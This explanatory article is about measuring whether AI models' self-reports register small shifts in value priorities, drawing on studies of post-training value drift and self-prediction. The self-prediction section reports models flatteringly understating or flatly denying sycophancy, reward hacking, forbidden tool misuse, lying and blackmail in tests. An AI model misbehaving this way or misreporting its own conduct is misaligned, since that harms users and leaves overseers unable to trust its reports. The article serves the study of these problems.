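# Whether an AI's own account of its values can register small shifts in its priorities, and how to measure such shifts

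## How value priorities can shift while the named values stay the same

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Developers then put these models through post-training, further training that teaches them to follow instructions and to favour some kinds of answer over others. An assistant's headline values are the few things it usually names when someone asks what it cares about, such as honesty and kindness.

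After another round of post-training, an assistant can list the same values as before and still act differently, because the list doesn't show how much each value counts. Suppose two editors both say they value honesty and kindness, and a nervous first-time author gives each of them a weak manuscript. One editor says it is not ready, while the other praises the dialogue and puts off discussing the rest. Both may have described themselves truthfully, but they differ in a value priority, which is how much one value counts against another when a choice cannot fully serve both.

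An AI's priorities among its values become observable only when those values conflict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this principle to test ten language models in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, treating a priority as a relative ordering of values. An ordering is a coarse measure, because a preference for honesty over kindness can weaken considerably before the order reverses.

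A developer or auditor who wants to know whether an update changed an assistant's priorities could ask it. Anything the system says about its own values or conduct is a self-report, whether in words, numbers or comparisons. How useful the answer is depends on its resolution, which is the smallest shift that a method can reliably distinguish from no shift. A self-report may be accurate but too coarse to show a small shift, just as a bathroom scale that reads in whole kilograms may be accurate but can't weigh a letter.

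### A model of the choice between two values

Take an assistant that weighs candour against sparing feelings. A user shows it a short story and asks whether to send it to a magazine. The assistant can give the candid answer (no, and here is why) or a gentle one. Each value has a stake in the situation. The candour stake, c, is how much the user stands to lose by not hearing the truth, and the feelings stake, f, is how much the candid answer would hurt. Each value also has a trade-off weight, the number that says how strongly its stake pulls the choice. With C for the weight on candour and F for the weight on feelings, the probability of the candid answer is

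P(candid) = σ(C·c − F·f + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero gives 50%, 0.5 gives 62% and 2 gives 88%. Negative numbers give probabilities below 50%, so −2 gives 12%. The constant b is a lean towards one option that doesn't depend on the stakes. An assistant that opens every reply with praise out of habit has a negative b. In the running example, b is zero.

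Before an update, the weight on candour is 2.0 and the weight on feelings is 1.5. Afterwards the weight on feelings is 1.9 and the weight on candour has not moved. Candour outweighs feelings both times, so an accurate ranking reads the same before and after. The choices do not:

| Candour stake | Feelings stake | Candid answers before (F = 1.5) | Candid answers after (F = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
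| 1 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 52% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 43% |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 14% |

With equal stakes of 1, the weighted difference drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the candid answer goes from being chosen in a clear majority of cases to being chosen close to half the time. If the author is a little more fragile, so that the feelings stake is 1.2, the usual choice reverses. The update changes nothing in the row with no feelings at stake, so a test made up of such cases would miss the shift.

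The weight on feelings rises by 0.4, from 1.5 to 1.9. A ranking of the two values would change only if that weight passed 2.0, so even an accurate ranking cannot show the rise.

Choices depend on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. If both weights doubled, to 4.0 and 3.0, their ratio would stay the same, but the probability of choosing the candid answer at equal stakes would rise from 62% to 73%, because larger weights make choices less random. It therefore helps to look at the ratio too. The weight on feelings rises from 0.75 to 0.95 of the weight on candour.

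### Three kinds of fine shift

A shift in weight is a change in how much each unit of a stake counts. For example, an assistant that used to count a unit of hurt at 1.5 now counts it at 1.9.

A system's switch point is the size of one stake at which it is equally likely to choose either option, and this point can shift. For example, with the candour stake held at 1, an assistant that used to favour gentleness once the feelings stake passed 1.33 may now favour it once that stake passes 1.05.

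A priority is context-specific when its weight depends on the situation. For example, the weight on feelings stays at 1.5 when the user asks about code and rises to 1.9 when the user mentions a bereavement.

A heavier weight on feelings and a change in the standing lean can have similar effects. Setting the expression inside σ to zero gives the switch point as (C·c + b) / F, so either change moves it. If the weights had stayed at 2.0 and 1.5 and b had slipped from 0 to −0.42, the switch point would again be 1.05, and the assistant would again give the candid answer 52% of the time at equal stakes. The two changes are distinguishable only further from the switch point. With no feelings at stake, the heavier weight leaves candid answers at 88%, while the new lean cuts them to 83%. With a feelings stake of 2, the figures are 14% and 19%. A tester who looks only near the switch point therefore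 cannot tell whether the assistant has become more responsive to hurt, as the heavier weight implies, or gentler in general, as the new lean does.

Real training has produced something close to the running example. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic responses. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points compared with the original models. The warm models were also more likely to confirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. This looks like a context-specific priority, though error rates alone cannot show whether the models gave more weight to feelings or became more inclined to agree. An average over contexts may hide such a change, since fine-tuning can move some measures of alignment far more than others (*How LLM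 Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, 2026) or even move them in opposite directions (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026).

### Weights that move during post-training

Training may change a model's priorities more often than it changes the values the model names. Showing this would require measuring both in the same model, before and after the same training.

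*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work on the weights. It uses a model of polite speech that Erica Yoon and colleagues fitted to human speakers in 2020. In the task, someone asks a speaker what they thought of a cake or poem the asker made. The language model is told the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, made up of four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing".

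Each reply has a total utility U made of three parts:

U = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × social value + ω₃ × presentation.

Information is high when a listener could work out the true rating from the reply. Social value is high when the reply leads the listener to infer a good rating, and so to feel good. Presentation is high when the reply makes the speaker seem to have a particular mix of honesty and kindness, described by a parameter φ that runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). The probability of a reply is proportional to exp(α × U), where α sets how strictly the choice follows utility. With only two possible replies, A and B, the probability of choosing A is σ(α × (U(A) − U(B))), which is the logistic model of the running example with α folded into the weights.

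People asked to be both informative and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which saves face while still conveying something true (Murthy and Qian, 2025, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*). To estimate ω, φ and α for a language model, Murthy and colleagues first asked it yes-or-no questions about which words suit which ratings, because otherwise a model that merely uses "good" loosely would look kind. They then counted its replies and found the parameter values that best account for the counts.

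They applied the method to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each went through one pass of supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example answers, and one pass of preference optimisation, in which it learned from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Combining the two models with two preference datasets and two algorithms, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gave eight configurations. They refitted the weights at evenly spaced points during the preference stage.

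Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of that stage. Both models ended with a higher weight on information when trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, and a higher weight on social value when trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model mattered more than either dataset or algorithm. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout, and the two did not converge. Under PPO, φ ended near 0.7 in all four combinations of model and dataset, while under DPO it came close to 1 for Qwen.

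In a separate set of commercial models, a system prompt to make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback, lowered the estimated weight on information and sharply lowered φ. Allowing a small amount of reasoning before the answer raised φ by 0.23. Comparisons of a model before and after training therefore need to keep the prompt and reasoning budget fixed, so that the effects of changing either aren't mistaken for effects of training.

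Murthy and colleagues' results are good evidence that ordinary post-training changes trade-off weights, at least for multiple-choice feedback on cakes and poems. They give no evidence about whether the models' stated values changed too, because the researchers never asked the models what they valued.

### Stances that move during post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used a different measure to follow models through both stages of post-training. They define a model's value on a topic as its probabilities of supporting, opposing or staying neutral. Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. The model under test wrote five free-form answers to each question, and GPT-4o judged the stance of each answer. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage.

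The experiments used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. For the smallest Llama model and the topic of immigration, the main results were:

| Training | Stance | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on WildChat (real user conversations) | neutral | +0.38 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca (synthetic instructions) | support | +0.15 |
| DPO, supportive answers preferred | support | +0.53 |
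| DPO, opposing answers preferred | oppose | +0.46 |
| SimPO, supportive answers preferred | support | +0.15 |
| PPO, supportive answers preferred | support | 0.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused much of the shift, and did so early in training. The move towards neutrality on WildChat was almost complete after 9% of the training steps. Preference optimisation on the standard datasets then changed comparatively little. On abortion, for example, no stance moved by more than 0.13 when the team trained on UltraFeedback with PPO, DPO or SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO), although SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the data, in which the better and worse answers usually take similar stances and differ in style. To remove this limit, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer. On this dataset,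 DPO moved stances a long way, but PPO still hardly moved them (last four rows of the table).

A model's stance on an issue is a poor measure of the weight it gives each value. Its answer on immigration may change because compassion now counts for more against public order, or because it has picked up a habit of declining to take sides. The WildChat result seems at least partly due to such a habit. Bhatia and colleagues checked 500 neutral conversations from that dataset and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussion. In the logistic model, a habit of refusing belongs in the constant b. Here too, nobody asked the models to describe their own values, so the study cannot show that their stated values stayed the same.

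*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with finer control over the training data, has the same gap. The study trained three base models on survey answers, varying the share that reflected one demographic group's opinions from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. When the models answered directly, without reasoning first, their answers to questions covered in training were more lopsided than the data. Checkpoints with similar final preferences also differed in firmness. Among those that leaned Republican after two stages of training, an intervention labelled "override" had a flip rate of 0.10 if the model had been neutral after the first stage and 0.02 if it had already leaned Republican by then.

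### What happens to the named values

The evidence that named values stay the same comes from other experiments. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models rewrote their own prompts over many rounds. Across 54 runs, three values, including honesty, kept appearing in every model's prompts. The analysis counts a value as shared if it appears in at least five of each model's nine runs. This count records whether a prompt names a value but doesn't measure how much weight the value has, so it would be the same before and after the update in the running example. The experiment also changed the models' prompts without retraining them.

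The test by Zhang and colleagues shows how far a model's abstract account of its values can differ from its concrete choices. They gave each model a 40-item questionnaire about values and then 1,440 questions that set two values against each other. A judge model scored the answers on a six-point scale, and the team centred the scores to show each value's standing relative to the others. Benevolence, meaning care for people close at hand, stood 0.64 points higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, and conformity stood 0.99 points lower. So a stable questionnaire profile would be weak evidence of stable priorities in use. However, both measurements came from the same unchanged models, so they do not show how training affects the account or the choices.

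Training can change the values a model states. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes training three models on survey answers that rated one target value lower. On descriptions the models had not seen, the rating of that value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points, while the other values moved by 0.18 to 0.56 on average. Self-descriptions also changed when training had a different target. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that the average moral self-assessment score of a group of models went from −0.32 to 0.04 after training on misaligned trivia answers. Both interventions were much stronger than a rise of 0.4 in one weight. It is still unknown whether training changes priorities more often than named values, because none of these studies tracked both through the same training.

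The closest case of a model's behaviour changing without a matching change in its self-description concerns a rule. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned to leave certain ingredients out of the dishes it described. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the model's score for stating its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The starting score was so low that the drop itself means little, but it is significant that such a large change in behaviour brought no rise. Yet the model's verbal self-report predicted whether it would avoid particular ingredients better than a probe of its internal activations did. The model failed specifically when asked to list its constraints, so the choice of question can determine whether a self-report registers a change at all.

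## Asking the model to describe its values in words

The simplest way to look for a shift is to ask the assistant the same question before and after the update. The question can be open, such as "What matters to you when someone shows you their writing?", or it can include a verbal scale, such as "How much do the writer's feelings count when you give feedback: very little, a little, a moderate amount, a lot or a great deal?" With an open question, someone has to decide whether "I try to be kind" expresses more concern than "I keep the writer's feelings in mind". A verbal scale avoids this by limiting the possible answers.

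In the running example, the weight on feelings rises from 1.5 to 1.9. Suppose the assistant answers "a moderate amount" both times. It may have no access to the weight, so its answer comes from somewhere else, such as a general idea of how AI assistants behave. It may have access, but the words may be too coarse to express the rise. Or the answer may slant towards what sounds good, whatever the weight is. These reasons can occur together, but each has its own pattern in the data:

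| Reason for the miss | After a much larger shift | On a finer scale | Compared with the same question about AI assistants in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Answer still doesn't follow the shift | No improvement | Predicts the model's conduct no better |
| Words too coarse | Answer changes | Smaller shifts begin to show | Predicts the model's conduct better |
| Flattering slant | Answer changes, unless it sits at one end of the scale | Little improvement | Makes the model look better |

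A constant bias in a model's self-description has little effect on comparisons over time. If a model understates how often it flatters people by 15 percentage points both before and after an update, the difference between its two answers is still correct. Comparisons are less reliable when answers fall at either end of the scale. A model that claims never to flatter anyone will give the same answer when its real rate rises from 10% to 25%. At the high end, a model may rate both honesty and kindness as extremely important because both sound good, so its ratings may not show a change in their relative priority. An update can also change the bias itself, which changes the model's description even if its behavior stays the same.

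### How much a ranking or a label can miss

A ranking changes only when one value's weight overtakes another's, so ranking candour and feelings doesn't reveal the update. Ranking more values helps only if the update happens to make two of their weights cross. For example, if the assistant also gave brevity a weight of 1.7, feelings would overtake brevity during the update and the ranking would change, but if brevity's weight were 1.2, the ranking would stay the same.

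Verbal labels also fail to register shifts that don't cross a boundary between labels. Five equal labels on a scale from 0 to 100 cover 20 points each. An upward shift of 5 points changes the label only if the starting point is in the label's top 5 points. If the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere within the label, the chance is 5/20, or 25%. More generally, a shift of d points changes a label of width w with probability d/w, as long as d is smaller than w.

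We can place the running example on such a scale by dividing the weight on feelings by the sum of the two weights. This share rises from 43% (1.5/3.5) to 49% (1.9/3.9).

| Number of labels | Points per label | Chance that a 5-point shift changes the label | Running example, 43 to 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25% | stays in 40–60 |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | stays in 40–50 |
| 20 | 5 | 100% | moves from 40–45 to 45–50 |

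Even ten labels would miss this shift. With five labels, the midpoints of neighbouring labels are 20 points apart, so a tester who looks at one label reads a 5-point shift as either no change or a 20-point change.

Asking about many situations partly solves this problem. If the weight rises by 5 points in each of 40 situations, and their starting points are spread evenly within the labels, about ten labels will change. Repeating one question can also help, but only if the answers vary. Suppose the assistant's position on the scale varies between answers with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the running example, the share of its answers at or above the middle label would then rise from 61% to 81%.

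Researchers already use finer verbal scales with language models, though to measure confidence rather than values. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and gives the ten-point probability range each one covers. Without these ranges, a model may use a word differently from the tester.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which a model turns a number into a word or short phrase for a probability, then turns the phrase back into a number. The experiment starts from 30 numbers per model and repeats each round trip five times. A tester could do the same with words for how important a value is, to see how much precision is lost. Some would be lost even if the model used the words perfectly. If five labels each cover 20 points of a 100-point scale, the best guess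 for each label is its midpoint, which is wrong by 5 points on average.

### How many levels people and models use

Adding labels helps only if the respondent can tell the extra levels apart. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments on absolute judgement, in which people identify a stimulus without another to compare it with. In one experiment, listeners numbered tones by pitch. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three and rarely did with four, but mistakes were frequent with five or more.

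Miller expressed such limits in bits, where each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely alternatives that a person can distinguish. People could distinguish about six levels of pitch (2.5 bits), about five of loudness and about four of the saltiness of water, but 10 to 15 positions of a pointer between two marks. The average over all the properties he reviewed was about 6.5 levels, with a range from 3 to 15. If someone could place a value at only 6.5 levels between 0 and 100, each level would cover about 15 points, and a 5-point shift would change the reported level about a third of the time.

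A longer list of possible answers did not raise the limit. In the pointer experiment, people who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed about as much information as people who could use only the positions that actually occurred. Listeners conveyed more when they rated tones on six separate properties, such as pitch, loudness and duration. Their ratings conveyed 7.2 bits in total, enough to identify about 150 different tones. By analogy, a tester may learn more from separate questions about softening criticism, leaving out faults and opening with praise than from one long scale for kindness.

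These experiments measured people's senses, so their limits may not apply to a language model describing its values. But models have a comparable habit of stating round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at exactly 100 on 68% of questions, but answered only 79% of those correctly.

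Answers cannot convey more information than their variety allows. By Miller's measure, the variety of these bunched confidence ratings was between 0.95 and 1.88 bits, equivalent to between two and four equally likely answers. This isn't a fixed limit on the models, since they got most of the questions right and so had reason to give many high ratings. But the preference for round numbers persisted when Dai and Wang changed the scale. Asked for a number from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose a multiple of five 77% of the time.

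The 0–20 scale worked best in their experiments. Every model's confidence ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones more efficiently on that scale than on the 0–100 scale. The 0–5 scale did worst. About twenty steps may therefore be a sensible starting point for rating values, though confidence in a test answer differs from the weight a model gives a value.

### Whether a self-description is about the model giving it

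A finer scale doesn't help if the model has no access to the quantity being measured. Access is hard to test because AI assistants resemble one another, so a model could describe itself fairly accurately just by knowing what assistants are usually like. A self-report's self-specific signal is the part of its accuracy that this general knowledge cannot explain.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked for this signal by having models predict their own behaviour. Their nine evaluations covered:

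- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- sycophancy, meaning giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees
- accuracy on test questions
- reward hacking, which here meant choosing an answer the model believed was wrong because it earned more points
- misuse of forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy at a customer's request
- handing such customers over to a human
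- blackmail and other serious harm in simulated workplaces.

They ran twelve models, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, with and without reasoning. The other six were small or mid-sized.

In each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed the behaviour under each of a set of conditions. For sycophancy, the conditions were academic subjects. A model might give up correct answers often in law but seldom in physics. They also described each condition to the model and asked in how many of 100 such situations it would act that way. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of +1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored 0.

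| What the answer draws on | Who the question is about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | the model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Description of two conflicting values | the model itself | +0.09 |
| Descriptions of two situations, as a paired comparison | the model itself | +0.22 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | the model itself | +0.19 |
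| The same measured rates, read by a separate model | the model under test | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | the model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items, with the other models' answers averaged | each of those models itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, with no question asked | nobody | +0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless for telling which conditions raised a model's rate of the behaviour. Asking in how many of 100 situations the model would put one of two conflicting values ahead of the other did little better, although this question comes closest to asking for a value priority. The best method that used only descriptions was paired comparison, in which the model chose which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour. Showing the model the exact items helped about as much, but predictions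 about AI agents in general were just as good as predictions about the model itself.

### What the controls rule out

Noise in the measured behaviour can lower the correlation even when a model has self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given that noise, and they dropped cases where the measurements were too unreliable or the behaviour hardly varied. In the typical remaining case, predictions from the exact items reached only 27% of that ceiling. Repeated predictions agreed closely, with a split-half reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, so erratic answering wasn't the cause.

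It was also possible that the models had nothing specific to know about themselves. If every model finds the same subjects hard, general knowledge is enough to predict all of them. To estimate how much of the reliable variation belongs to one model, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.90 and c is 0.92, the share is about 4%. That was roughly the figure for accuracy on test questions, so a failure of self-knowledge there means little. On breaking airline policy the share was about 97%, which leaves much more room for self-knowledge. The estimate is an upper bound, because a model could have a stable habit that no self-report could ever express.

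The models may have misunderstood what the researchers were measuring. Showing them the exact items removes most of that doubt for single-turn tests, but less of it for long tasks, where the models saw only the opening state. Explaining the measurement procedure without the items did not improve the smaller models' predictions. The models might also have known the answer and hidden it. To test this, the researchers gave some of them lists of behaviours and asked only how many they would show. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour estimates its rate without the model having to admit to it. The correlation was 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10), which makes simple reluctance an unlikely explanation, though the study could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

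Other controls tested whether the successful predictions were about the model itself. With the exact items shown, asking about AI agents in general instead of "you" made no reliable difference. But the surrounding description still addressed the model as "you", so the model might have predicted its own response and attributed it to agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the description in the third person for the six smaller models and varied only the subject of the final question. The correlations were +0.07 for the model itself and +0.06 for a typical assistant. With the exact items shown, they were +0.37 and +0.38.

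The other models' averaged answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24). This comparison favours the averaged answers a little, because averaging cancels some individual errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers with each model's behaviour in turn. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

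The models also showed no advantage in using their own records. Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model, predicted the tested models better from their measured rates than they did themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been better at reading such records, so the researchers also had each smaller model read the records of all six. The correlations averaged +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's.

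Some self-specific signal may remain. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' average behaviour could predict, predictions from the exact items kept a correlation of +0.12 (interval +0.05 to +0.20), mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. But a model could also get this result by reading the items well in a way that the other models' average behaviour doesn't reflect. For direct self-report, the remaining correlation was +0.04, and its interval included zero.

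### Flattering answers and flat denials

Asking models about themselves did change their answers, mostly by making them more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were shown the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it carries less weight than the comparisons they had specified beforehand.

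A more flattering answer can also be the more accurate one. From descriptions alone, the models underestimated their own reward hacking by only 2 points on average, but overestimated that of agents in general by 31. They underestimated misuse of forbidden tools in both cases, by 42 points for themselves and 35 for agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general is a useful check for slant, but those answers also need to be checked against behaviour.

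When asked from a description whether they would misuse forbidden tools, all the models denied it in every condition. These direct answers were useless, with a correlation of 0.00, but the models may still have known something relevant. On the same evaluation, the correlation reached +0.21 with paired comparison and +0.26 when the question was about agents in general. This pattern fits a flattering bias that pushed the direct answers to the bottom of the scale. The higher correlation for agents in general suggests that the hidden knowledge was mostly about AI agents, not the particular model.

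The wording of the question seems to matter. "Would you do this?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about a typical assistant invites an estimate of frequency. In the third-person experiment with smaller models, 75% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 54% of those about a typical assistant. Describing the misconduct explicitly could also make denial more common. One Gemini model's average estimate of its own reward-hacking rate was 75% when the description was vague, and 0% when the description made clear that the behaviour meant choosing a wrong answer for points. So if a question spells out the disreputable side of a trade-off, answers that varied under neutral wording may stop varying.

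### No detectable improvement in the frontier models

The three frontier models were not detectably better at direct self-report than the smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar compared them on four evaluations, leaving out the agentic ones because some frontier models almost never misbehaved there. The frontier models' average correlation was 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When models saw the exact items, the average correlation was +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones. Asking about AI agents in general worked just as well for the frontier models.

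The interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement. Across all twelve entries, models that scored higher on test questions also tended to give better self-reports, but the study had too few models to rule out chance (p ≈ 0.12).

### Knowing which situations matter and registering a change

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict which situations raise their rate of a behaviour, but not whether a model's description of itself changes when the model does. A model can do perfectly on either test and fail the other. Suppose a model breaks a rule 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three situations, and an update raises the rates to 30%, 50% and 70%. If it predicts 20%, 40% and 60% both before and after the update, its predictions correlate perfectly with its behaviour each time, even though they haven't changed. If it predicts 40% for every situation before and 50% for every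 situation after, it scores 0 each time, but its predictions rise by exactly as much as the true rates.

The low correlations are still a reason for caution. A model that cannot tell where its rate is high may well fail to notice that the rate has risen, and a report based on general knowledge of AI assistants would not obviously change when one of them is updated. But the study measured rates of behaviour, not trade-off weights, and its models had not just had one priority shifted by an update. Fine-tuning on records of their own behaviour did teach some models to make narrow predictions about themselves, although it also changed their behaviour. In other experiments, models gave fairly accurate numbers for weights that researchers had trained into them, so whether a model can report a weight may depend on how it acquired the weight and how the tester asks.

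## Asking the model for numerical weights

A tester can also ask the assistant for its trade-off weights as numbers. The tester names the attributes (the things that vary between situations), states how far each can vary, and asks how much each counts. The tester repeats the question in separate conversations and averages the answers. Each conversation has to start empty, because a model that can see its earlier choices may work out its weights from them, as any reader could.

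For the running example, the question could be:

"You are choosing between candid and gentle feedback on a short story. The harm to the writer from not hearing the truth could range from nothing to a year of pointless submissions. Candid feedback could cause anything from no hurt to a ruined week. If the difference between no harm and a year of pointless submissions counts for 100 in your choice, how much does the difference between no hurt and a ruined week count?"

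Suppose both ranges correspond to stakes from 0 to 1. The weight on candour is 2.0, so an accurate assistant would answer 75 before the update (1.5/2.0) and 95 after it (1.9/2.0). The answer is a ratio, so it would stay the same if both weights doubled, even though the assistant's choices would become less random.

Averaging removes noise only if the answers vary. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely output, the same prompt tends to give the same answer. The tester therefore needs to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the attributes, and use the same set of prompts before and after the update. Counting the invalid answers also helps, because if an update makes the assistant refuse more often, the second average covers a different set of prompts from the first.

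### Why a weight needs a range

Someone choosing a flat cannot say how important rent is without knowing how much the rents differ. If the rents are within £5 a month of each other, rent hardly matters, but if they differ by £1,000, it may decide the choice. A pound is worth the same to the person in both cases. So "How important is rent?" has no definite answer unless the question includes a range of rents, and people who aren't given a range have to imagine their own.

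The same is true of values. The most that the feelings stake can contribute to the assistant's choice is the weight on feelings multiplied by the range of the stake. With the candour stake still running from 0 to 1 and counting for 100, the accurate answers would be:

| Range of the feelings stake | Before the update (F = 1.5) | After the update (F = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 38 | 48 |
| 0 to 1 | 75 | 95 |
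| 0 to 2 | 150 | 190 |

Leaving out the range can make a shift appear where there is none. An assistant whose weight on feelings had stayed at 1.5 would also answer 95 if it imagined stakes of up to 1.27 instead of 1. An update that only made the assistant imagine more fragile writers would then look like one that made it care more about hurting them.

Decision analysts handle this problem with swing weighting. The respondent imagines an option that is worst on every attribute and picks the attribute they would most like to move from worst to best. That move, or swing, counts for 100, and the respondent rates the other swings against it. The question about the short story is a simple version with two swings.

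John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, used two related methods. In "trading off", people state what change in the most important attribute would be worth as much as a standard change in each of the others. In "pricing out", they put a sum of money on each standard change. A trade-off question is a useful check on a rating. An assistant that gives the feelings swing 75 should also say that a rise of 0.75 in the candour stake would balance a rise of 1 in the feelings stake. If the two answers disagree, at least one doesn't reflect the weight.

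### Reports of weights that training put there

To check whether a reported weight is accurate, a researcher needs to know the real one. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained known, random weights into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats. Each agent's options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats, and the agent had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. A negative weight on ceiling height meant that the agent preferred low ceilings.

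For each option, the researchers scaled every attribute from the bottom to the top of its range, multiplied it by the agent's weight for that attribute and added up the results. The agent chose the option with the higher total. Fifty choices for each agent produced 5,000 training examples, none of which mentioned the weights.

After training, each model made 50 new choices on behalf of each agent. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these choices, which finds the weights that best account for them:

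P(A) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅), where dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of attribute i for options A and B, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. This is the logistic model from the running example, but with five attributes, each measured against its own range. The fitted weights closely matched the intended ones, so the training had worked.

The researchers then showed each model ten more pairs of options per agent, each in a fresh conversation. They asked the model to rate how heavily it was weighting each attribute, from −100 to 100, instead of choosing an option. For each agent, they averaged the ten answers and compared them with the weights fitted to the model's choices. They also asked the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices, the same questions.

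| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights fitted to choices | .84 | .87 |
| Original model's reports and trained model's fitted weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained model's reports and its own fitted weights | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after practice at accurate reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Weights the training had not touched, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| Weights the training had not touched, after practice | .71 | .70 |

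The first three rows are strong evidence that a model can report something about weights it has learned only from examples. A model can't use common sense to guess whether Macbeth prefers low ceilings, and the original models' reports were close to useless. The models also never saw their own choices while reporting.

Plunkett and colleagues gave the models practice through a second round of fine-tuning, which they call introspection training. They trained each model on the reporting question for 50 of the agents, with the intended weights as the right answers, and tested it on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The improvement was large for so few examples, and the models could not have simply memorised the answers, because the test agents had different random weights.

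Practice also improved reports about 100 agents that had not appeared in training. The models had to choose for these agents, for example which cereal Jean Valjean would like, using preferences they already had. This matters for testing an assistant, because its weight on feelings doesn't come from random numbers in an experiment either. But common sense can make these reports more accurate, since it may shape both the model's choices for Jean Valjean and its guess about the weights behind them.

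Plunkett and colleagues defined each attribute's weight over a range but did not state the ranges in the reporting question. The models could have learned the ranges from the training examples, but if they learned them imperfectly, their reports may have been less accurate than they would have been with a swing question.

### Newer models and different training

Both models date from 2024. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families. They trained each model on 100 characters and averaged 24 reports per character. They averaged their correlations over characters, while the original study pooled the weights of all its agents, so the two studies' correlations are only roughly comparable.

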